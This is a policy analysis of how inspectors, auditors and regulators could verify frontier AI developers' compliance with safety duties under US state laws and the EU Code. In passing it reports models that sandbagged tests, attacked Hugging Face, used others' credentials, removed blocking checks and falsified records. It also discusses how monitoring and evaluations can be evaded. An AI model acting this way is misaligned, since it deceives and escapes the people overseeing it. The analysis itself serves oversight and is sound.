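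Incident counts record harm or near misses rather than predict them, but they depend on how hard people look. Anthropic had counted no break-ins from its tests until it reviewed its records and found three in 141,006 runs, or about 2 per 100,000 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6). A regulator that punished high counts would reward developers for not searching. Small counts also vary by chance. If a developer reports four incidents one year and one the next, its safety may not have changed. When five incidents are spread randomly over two years, a fall at least that large happens about 19% of the time.

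A regulator can estimate how many incidents the count leaves out by planting harmless ones in a developer's systems. AISI similarly checked how many cases its cheating monitor missed by testing it on examples that people had already identified. If the developer detects 16 of 20 planted incidents, its monitoring finds about 80%, so 40 reported real incidents would suggest a true total of about 50. The estimate is too low if real incidents are harder to notice than planted ones.

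Response times need two separate measurements, one from the start of an incident until someone notices it, and the other from then until the developer has contained it. An inspector can easily test the second with a staged incident. The first is harder to measure because the developer may never learn when an incident it missed began.

### Using a number as a trigger

Defenders of imperfect measures can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a number doesn't have to prove a model is safe if it is used only to choose which models to examine more closely. A smoke detector is useful in the same way, even though it can't measure how dangerous a fire is and sometimes goes off when there isn't one.

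OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar combination of fixed tests, monitoring of models in training and use, and audits that search for failures. According to Infobae, OpenAI uses the fixed tests to compare models and notice when one gets worse, while its audits give AI agents a lot of computing power to find problems. These audits found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them, and fabricated records.

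A hypothetical example shows when a trigger is worth using. Suppose developers release 40 models a year, four of them dangerous, and a full examination costs $2 million. Examining every model would cost $80 million a year. If a capability score flags 95% of the dangerous models and 30% of the others, the regulator examines about 15 models a year for $29 million and misses one dangerous model every five years. If dangerous models sandbag and the score flags only half of them, the regulator misses two a year. False alarms cost money in both cases, but the trigger's value depends almost entirely on how many dangerous models it misses.

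Capability tests are more likely to understate a model's abilities than to overstate them, and this direction of error matters most when interpreting a score. A model can fail a task that it is able to do, but it is much harder for it to pass one that it is not, provided that the tester excludes successes from cheating. A high score is therefore good evidence that a duty should start, but a low score is weak evidence that it should not. A model's behavior during testing cannot change the measured size of its training run, so compute works well as a first filter if the threshold is low enough to include efficient models. The law's amendment procedure determines who may lower the threshold later.

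A trigger also fails if the closer examination it prompts relies on the same flawed evidence. If a model recognizes the first test as a test, a longer version will probably not help, and the examiner should instead examine records of real use or the model's internals. Finally, the result has to expire. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold.

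The main danger is that a trigger turns into a safe harbor, so that a developer with a score just below the line claims to have shown that its model is safe. The drafter can rule this out in the clause itself:

> A score of 40% or more requires a full examination before release. A lower score does not show that the model is safe, and the score lapses when the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards. Each year the regulator shall also examine at least three randomly chosen models that scored below 40%.

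The random examinations let the regulator discover whether the score has stopped working. Three a year would be too few to measure precisely how often a rare error occurs, but finding a single dangerous model would justify replacing the test.

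## How would an inspector find out whether a requirement was met?

A score that triggers a full examination is useful only if somebody can carry out the examination. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is one of the most detailed public accounts of such work. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days in OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026, studying how and why the company's models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had invited them, and they had none of an inspector's legal powers, but they faced most of the practical problems an inspector would face.

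### From the scope to the second visit

Suppose an inspector visits a developer to check three of the earlier example duties: keep test machines disconnected from the internet, require two approvals before any account reads the model weights, and report incidents within 72 hours.

The inspector starts by setting the scope: the duties, models and dates to examine. Whoever sets it has a lot of control over what the inspection can find. OpenAI limited the summer investigation to seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13. The company excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its plans for preventing a repeat. An inspector with legal authority would set the scope alone and could widen it, for example if an access log showed a storage system nobody had mentioned.

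The inspector would next request the register of weight copies, the access log, the list of test machines, the incident register and the results of every test since the last visit. The inspector should also ask how the developer extracted each file, and order the developer not to delete anything relevant. METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but its team returned for two more to clarify how OpenAI had put together the data, and for another two because the set of transcripts was incomplete.

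Interviews help the inspector understand the documents. Asking an engineer "Show me how you would open the weights today" is better than asking "Do you follow the access policy?", because the engineer has to demonstrate the process. The inspector can also ask a security officer and a contractor the same question separately, and check any disagreement against the logs. An interview alone is weak evidence, since people misremember and may want to protect their employer.

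The inspector then takes a sample of the logs and re-runs some of the developer's tests. Suppose the developer reported that its model refused 97% of 1,000 dangerous requests. The inspector repeats 200 of them and gets 184 refusals, or 92%. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The developer has to explain the difference, but the gap doesn't prove dishonesty, because the developer may have tested an earlier version or used other settings.

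In direct testing, the inspector runs tests that the developer hasn't seen. The inspector tries to open websites from a test machine and to copy a dummy file out of storage. The inspector can also question the model through an ordinary customer account.

A written finding should state the requirement, the evidence and how serious the failure is. The developer should be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. This is hard when the inspector depends on an invitation. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work, and its comments also led to changes in emphasis and tone. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgment calls. An inspector with a right of entry would have less reason to worry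 about future invitations.

Each finding then needs a deadline, and the inspector returns to repeat the check that failed. If two accounts in the sample lacked approvals, closing them probably won't fix the underlying problem. The developer has to search all its accounts for missing approvals and find out how these two got through, and the inspector has to draw a new sample.

### How many records to read

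A developer that often changes its models, filters and tools may create thousands of release records, the files that show who tested and approved each change. An inspector cannot read them all but can choose some at random. If 5% of the records are defective, each one chosen has a 95% chance of being sound, so the chance that 59 records include at least one defect is:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95.2%

If 5% of a developer's records are defective, an inspector has to read 59 of them, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one defective record. That number is almost the same whether the developer has 4,000 records or 400,000. In a small collection, the inspector needs fewer records but a larger share of them. If two of 40 records are defective, the inspector has to read 31 for the same 95% chance, and might as well read all 40.

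If an inspector samples 59 of 4,000 records and finds no defects, nearly 200 of the 4,000 could still be defective. To have a 95% chance of detecting a defect rate of 1%, the inspector needs to sample 299 records, and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. If the inspector finds three defects among the 59, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

The inspector should define what counts as a defect before reading any records, and choose the sample only after the developer has handed over the complete list. Otherwise the developer could tidy up the chosen records. Random sampling can reveal carelessness, which leaves many defects, but it will probably miss a single forgery. If one of 4,000 approvals is forged, a random sample of about 60 has about a 1.5% chance of including it. The inspector should therefore also pick out suspicious records, such as approvals signed minutes before a release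 or edited months later, and count these separately because they are not representative.

Sampling can also be used to check transcript analysis done by AI. The team at OpenAI had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a post by Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt saying that the output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. An inspector could have people reread 59 randomly chosen transcripts. If they agree with the AI on all of them, its error rate is probably below 5%. That may be enough for counting common events, but not for finding the one transcript that explains how an attack began.

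### What each kind of access can verify

| Access | What the inspector can use | What it can verify | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Safety framework, published test results | That the developer published a framework on time and covered every topic | Whether anyone follows it |
| Query access | The model's answers, ideally also with safeguards switched off | Capability scores and safeguard failure rates | How the developer guards the weights, and what it decided |
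| Internal records | Logs, approvals, incident files, computing records | Deadlines, approvals, compute thresholds, tests due before release | Anything that nobody wrote down |
| Model internals | Weights, the model's internal activity, training data | Whether the released model is the tested one; some signs of concealed abilities | How the company behaves |
| Staff and premises | Interviews, offices, machines | Whether practice matches policy, and whether a machine is isolated | What people conceal or do not know |

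Evaluators have worked with several kinds of access to developers' models and information. For its June review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could query the final model, a "railfree" version, and a version that showed its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire, and its communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. For an earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a wider exercise that covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and information on how the companies used them.

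More technical access does not necessarily help an inspector check compliance. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements giving four research organizations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) access to some of the material its own researchers use, including unreleased models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An inspector checking those would learn more from the minutes of a release meeting than from a model's weights.

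Access to staff varies too. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees talk to each other. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

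Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm. This rule has some merit, since a casual remark is poor evidence. For a legal inspection, it would be better to let the inspector demand the record that would confirm or disprove the remark.

Anthropic gave METR broader access in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it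 covers. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers get a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can report "no problems found" after very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence a result deserves. The dates and costs are the paper's estimates from January 2026, and it describes the costs as very uncertain.

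| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need skilled testing; practice that differs from the documents; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
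| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, safety documents, computing records, interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; all models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
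| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible for now. Its 2027 dates were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side must assume that the other may cheat. It would probably need government involvement.

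The largest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor reproduces some of the developer's tests and relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. METR's work at Anthropic seems closest to this level, since AAL-3 would require access to everything, including the architecture. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. A law that only requires an "independent audit" could therefore be satisfied by an audit that cannot detect a lie, so the drafter should state the level or list the access the auditor must have.

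An audit can also give a misleading picture of a company even if it is right about what it examined. The public model may be well controlled while an internal tool with wider permissions is not. Somebody may relax a filter the day after the audit. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination, and a developer with an excellent customer login system may leave its stored model weights exposed. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls these abstraction errors, and they are its main reason for auditing whole companies instead of single models.

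### Scheduled audits, surprise visits and resident examiners

A scheduled audit gives the developer time to collect records and make the right people available. It suits things that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests examining these once or twice a year. Releases and incidents should trigger their own reviews, and software should monitor settings that can change within hours.

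The notice also gives the developer time to clean up. Suppose a test machine is wrongly connected to the internet on 10% of days. A developer that knows the audit date will disconnect it beforehand, and the inspector will find nothing. An unannounced visit on a random day has a 10% chance of finding the connection, and twelve such visits in a year have a 72% chance of finding it at least once. Surprise visits are most useful for conditions that a developer can fix overnight, and add little when the inspector only needs to read last year's minutes.

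A resident examiner is permanently based at the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. Its regulations (10 CFR 50.70) legally require the company to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, so "employee-level access" is an old idea. Staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Individual inspectors normally leave a site after seven years at most, to keep them from growing too close to the people they oversee.

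The Federal Reserve assigns standing teams to the largest American banks. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would create a similar federal team for AI developers, while other officials would test the developers' models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic also uses the comparison with banks to explain its arrangement with METR but concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

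Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, whereas six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His company sells security services, but his point about volume is hard to dispute, since three people at OpenAI faced more material than they could read.

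Stationing inspectors on site doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed either. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had found weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. A resident program for AI would need firm deadlines for correction and, preferably, occasional visits by inspectors who aren't based at the developer.

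### What an inspector cannot see without help

Models that a developer uses only internally are the easiest to overlook. An internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release was the main driver of the attack on Hugging Face, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An inspector who started from the list of public products would not have examined it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behavior to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

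An inspector can look for undeclared models by accounting for the chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips for 90 days, which makes 9 million chip-days, and its records explain 8.1 million of them. With chips that perform 10^15 operations per second at their peak and run at 40% of it, the unexplained 900,000 chip-days could contain this much training:

900,000 × 86,400 × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

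That is below California's threshold of 10^26, but a training run that used the same unexplained share for a year would exceed it. Idle or broken chips may explain the gap, so the inspector also needs maintenance records. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that such accounting is technically difficult and that auditors at the lower assurance levels will probably have to trust the company's figures.

Inspectors can deal with deleted records more easily if the law's drafters planned for them. Numbered entries make gaps visible, cloud providers and contractors may hold copies, and the daily digital fingerprint in the illustrative incident clause would reveal later changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that when a company refuses access without good reason, auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. A law could apply the same principle when a developer is missing a record it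 had a duty to keep.

The models may also falsify records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications by the models, all of them small. So developers should also log network traffic and commands on a system that the model under test cannot reach.

A test that nobody ran leaves no record to sample, so the inspector has to start from the list of released versions and ask for the record of each test they needed. Computing records can also show that a developer ran a test five times and reported only the best result. But an inspector can identify a missing test only if the law or the developer's framework required it. If neither required a test of whether models could cooperate with one another, and the developer never thought of running one, every file would look complete.

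### Incident reports and whistleblowers

People inside the company can tell an inspector what is missing from the files. Under ARI's plan, an incident report or a protected disclosure by an employee could trigger an unscheduled examination. An inspector could also check the company's incident reports against other sources, such as the claims in a lawsuit. In November, California sued OpenAI and alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

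Employees will talk to outsiders only if they think it is safe, and a dispute at OpenAI has made that less certain. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had said wrong or give him anything in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he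 denied. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers' joint letter said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI also described a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter had outlined. It said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, forgives good-faith mistakes, and generally keeps employment matters private.

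These statements aren't enough to reconcile the two accounts, because OpenAI's refers to conduct that it does not describe. The letter's three main recommendations, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, were that OpenAI bring in outside auditors as promised, keep its models monitorable, and support open discussion between its researchers and the rest of the field. The company said it strongly agreed. The researchers also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who have to guess what the rules are will probably tell an evaluator less.

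For inspectors with legal authority, a statute can supply the rule:

> An employee or contractor may give an inspector any information about a duty under this Act without telling the developer. The developer shall not dismiss or penalize anyone for doing so. If it dismisses a person within a year of such a disclosure, it shall prove that it had another reason. This section protects only disclosures to an inspector.

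The last sentence protects the developer's legitimate secrets. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could exploit the burden of proof by contacting the inspector first, but a developer that keeps ordinary personnel records should usually be able to show that poor work was the reason for the firing.

### Secrets, copies and scarce people

Developers have good reasons to be nervous about inspectors, because evaluators could take valuable methods to a competitor and sometimes need the information a company most wants to protect in order to judge a risk. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the models' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* lists two safeguards under discussion: company employees would watch embedded evaluators at work,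 and those evaluators could not work at another developer at the same time.

Both have drawbacks. An employee who watches every test learns what the inspector is looking for, but *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for test environments that the developer can neither observe nor influence. Checking what inspectors take out of the building would be better than watching what they do there. The ban on working for competitors further shrinks the small pool of available experts and prevents them from comparing companies. METR has a narrower solution at Anthropic. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

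An inspector's own files are a security risk too. A regulator that kept copies of five developers' security plans would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to steal model weights. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The usual way to protect sensitive material is to keep it at the developer's premises, where inspectors can read it on the developer's machines and take away only their notes. Companies planning a merger use similar arrangements: "clean rooms", which are isolated environments for confidential data, and "clean teams", whose members take no part in decisions where the data would create a conflict of interest. Inspectors can also keep a digital fingerprint of a document, instead of a copy, to detect whether the developer later alters it.

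When an inspector tests the model itself, secure hardware can hide the weights from the inspector and the test questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that they had used it only on small systems that were not in production.

The audits look affordable. Two AAL-2 audits a year at each of five developers would cost at least $10 million at the January estimate. That estimate may be low, since a six-day METR investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Some entire AAL-1 audits would cost that much. Even so, AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their joint evaluation work.

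Qualified inspectors are hard to find because they have to understand AI training, security and how companies hide mistakes, and developers want to hire many of the same people. ARI expects that a government could maintain the necessary expertise, but probably not enough to examine every developer continuously. It makes sense for inspectors with ordinary technical training to do routine checks, such as opening websites from a test machine or reading 59 approvals, so that the few experts can concentrate on re-running difficult tests and asking what the developer forgot to test.

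## How checkable are the laws already in force?

To check compliance, officials in the three American states with frontier safety laws must rely mostly on what developers are required to publish or send them. None of the laws gives officials a right to enter a developer's offices and read its logs. Only Illinois requires an independent audit (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the main duties in Illinois's SB 315 start a year later.

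The state laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York bill rewrote the RAISE Act before that act took effect.

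The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, explains how developers can show that they comply. Kodama and Chen name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance by other adequate means and may face more requests for information.

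| Duty | Where it applies | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework that covers ten topics | All three states | From public documents |
| Publish a report with each new model | All three states | From public documents |
| Publish a summary and a redacted copy of the annual audit | Illinois | From public documents |
| Follow the published framework | All three states | With access, if the promise is specific |
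| Report serious incidents on time | All three states and the EU | With access |
| Send regular summaries of the risks from internal use | All three states | With access |
| Keep unredacted copies of published documents for five years | All three states | With access |
| Give model evaluators enough time before release (at least 20 business days recommended) | EU Code | With access |
| Describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic | New York | Not checkable as written |
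| Update the framework "as appropriate" | All three states | Not checkable as written |
| Make no materially misleading statement, unless in good faith and reasonable | All three states | Not checkable as written |
| Take "appropriate" security measures | EU Code | Not checkable as written |

A duty that is not checkable as written can still be enforceable. Courts often decide what was reasonable or misleading, but before a court rules, two competent inspectors could disagree, and the developer can't be sure of the answer.

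### What a reader can check online

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

A missing report is easy to notice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. But in July 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results.

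A poor report is harder to fault, because the laws set no minimum content for the summaries. The sentence "We assessed biological risk and found it acceptable" arguably summarizes both an assessment and its result. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This format would help a researcher compare many releases, but it would not show whether the figures were true.

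Outsiders can also track changes to a framework by saving copies of the web page. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. But only the company's own records show when the 30 days began. The deadline also means a company could drop a promise on March 1 and not tell the public until March 31.

### What only access can settle

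Incident reports go to public authorities, and all three states exempt them from public records requests. The deadlines vary widely:

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
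| Illinois | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| EU Code | European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states also require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The EU Code goes further by requiring updates after the first report, at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. These reports must include a root cause analysis.

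The state deadlines apply to few events. The California Legislature defined a "critical safety incident" as theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. Deception counts only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. New York and Illinois copied this definition.

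These laws therefore don't require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, even those of the world's most capable model, unless someone is hurt. The EU Code requires a report within five days.

The attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified either. It caused no serious damage, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*, so it could qualify only under the part of the definition about deception. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to elicit deception of OpenAI. The company could reply that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk, and the law provides no way to measure whether it did.

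SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition, which includes theft of model weights that damages property. The chapter protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

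The list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators, so the chapter would not obviously protect an employee for talking to METR. Talking to METR was one of the issues when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Illinois has similar protections, but its law appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but Section 30 is a general clause about other legal duties, and the whistleblower protections are in Section 20.

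In California, nobody outside the company has a routine right to check whether a developer follows its framework. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, which gave the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires no audits. A later analysis for the California Legislature lists other late changes: the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and developers no longer had to publish assessments of models used internally. The state receives confidential summaries of these assessments instead. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, predicted that audit provisions could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).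 California has since legislated separately on outside verifiers.

Illinois's auditors will have access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and restrict the notes they take. The act does not expressly entitle them to interview staff, query a model or access a machine. An auditor could be allowed to read a record that a test machine had no internet connection, but not to check this by trying to open a website on the machine. An audit based only on documents would rank near the bottom of the assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

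The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks and transparency reports. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is in the next section, so the auditor doesn't have to check it. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Such standards exist for company accounts, but as of January 2026 those for frontier AI weren't detailed enough.

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". If a developer skipped a promised test for two of 40 releases, one auditor might call that substantial compliance and another might not. The Illinois General Assembly reduced this problem by also requiring a description of every material deviation and the rationale for it. A reader who disagrees with the verdict can still learn about the two skipped tests, unless the developer redacts them.

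Illinois officials may also see less than the auditor does, because the developer sends them a redacted copy. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The act's public records exemption assumes that officials will sometimes hold an unredacted report, but no clause obliges the developer to hand one over. One sentence would fix this:

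> The developer shall give the Attorney General the unredacted report on request.

The EU has the strongest powers of access. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Under the Code, evaluation teams, including outside ones, should have adequate staff, computing power and access to the model, which may include its internal activity and a version with minimal safeguards. If a developer releases a model every six or seven weeks, the recommended 20 business days for evaluation would take up more than half of that time.

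A signatory to the Code can skip outside evaluation if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The Code defines this phrase, but someone still has to compare the models before any outside evaluation. A developer that overestimates its new model's safety could therefore miss the evaluation that would have corrected the mistake.

### Words without a test

California requires a framework to describe how a developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. An official in New York would have a better case against a framework that promised only "industry-leading security". But two officials could still disagree about whether a page on securing model weights was detailed enough.

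Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original RAISE Act lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act lets the new office in New York add specificity later by writing rules to implement the law. Those rules could, for example, define "in detail" as a list of facts that every framework must contain. The office may also add reporting duties and require developers to submit their frameworks.

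California gave no agency a similar power. The Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations that recognize federal incident rules as equivalent, and the Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law's definitions. The department must aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify, but the law does not apply that principle to the safety duties. A vague duty in SB 53 will probably stay vague until a court interprets it or the Legislature amends it.

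To enforce the ban on misleading statements, an inspector can use records to check whether a statement was accurate, but often can't use them to establish what the developer's staff knew. Suppose a developer publishes that its safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests, and an inspector finds from the test results that the true figure was 92%. The developer hasn't broken the law if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances, so the inspector also has to find out what its staff knew.

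The EU Code's requirement for "appropriate" security measures has the same weakness. A signatory's security goal must name outside criminals, insiders and models that try to copy themselves, and an inspector can easily check that it does. But it takes judgment to decide whether the measures would stop these threats, although the Commission can at least demand evidence.

The state laws avoid this difficulty because they do not require a particular level of safety. A developer whose framework allowed almost any risk could comply with all three, and an Illinois auditor would have to confirm its compliance.

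### Enforcing a company's own promises

Under SB 53, a company that fails to follow its own published framework violates the law. The state Attorney General can then sue, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. In New York and Illinois, later violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million each.

Violations are easier to prove when a commitment is specific. Stelling and colleagues report that Microsoft committed to re-evaluating its models at least every six months. If a law made that commitment binding, records of a nine-month gap between evaluations would clearly show a violation. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", and a violation of that wording would be hard to prove because it requires almost nothing of the company.

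This gives lawyers a reason to prefer the second kind of sentence. Suppose a developer promises to finish its biological tests 20 days before every release, makes ten releases a year and has a 10% chance of missing the deadline each time. It has a 65% chance of at least one violation a year:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

On average, the company would commit one violation a year and risk $1 million in penalties, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. If it promised to finish the tests "in good time", it would risk almost nothing. It would also avoid having a court declare that it broke a safety promise, which may worry it more than the fine.

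The small penalty therefore gives companies little reason either to keep their promises or to make them vaguer. Raising it to $100 million without requiring more specific promises would strengthen both incentives. A legislature has to set minimum content for the promises before it raises the penalty, or at least at the same time.

Developers also have reasons to promise more. Customers, employees and investors read these documents, and a company that deletes a commitment must explain why. In February 2026, Anthropic released a third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, without its earlier commitments to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues note that the company published extensive reasons for the change. SB 53 requires this kind of explanation for a material change, but it doesn't require the explanation to be convincing or the company to keep the commitment.

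Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, but Stelling and colleagues assessed the company's scaling policy because it was more comprehensive. A company with two documents may argue that only the shorter one is binding. That argument might fail, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which could describe both.

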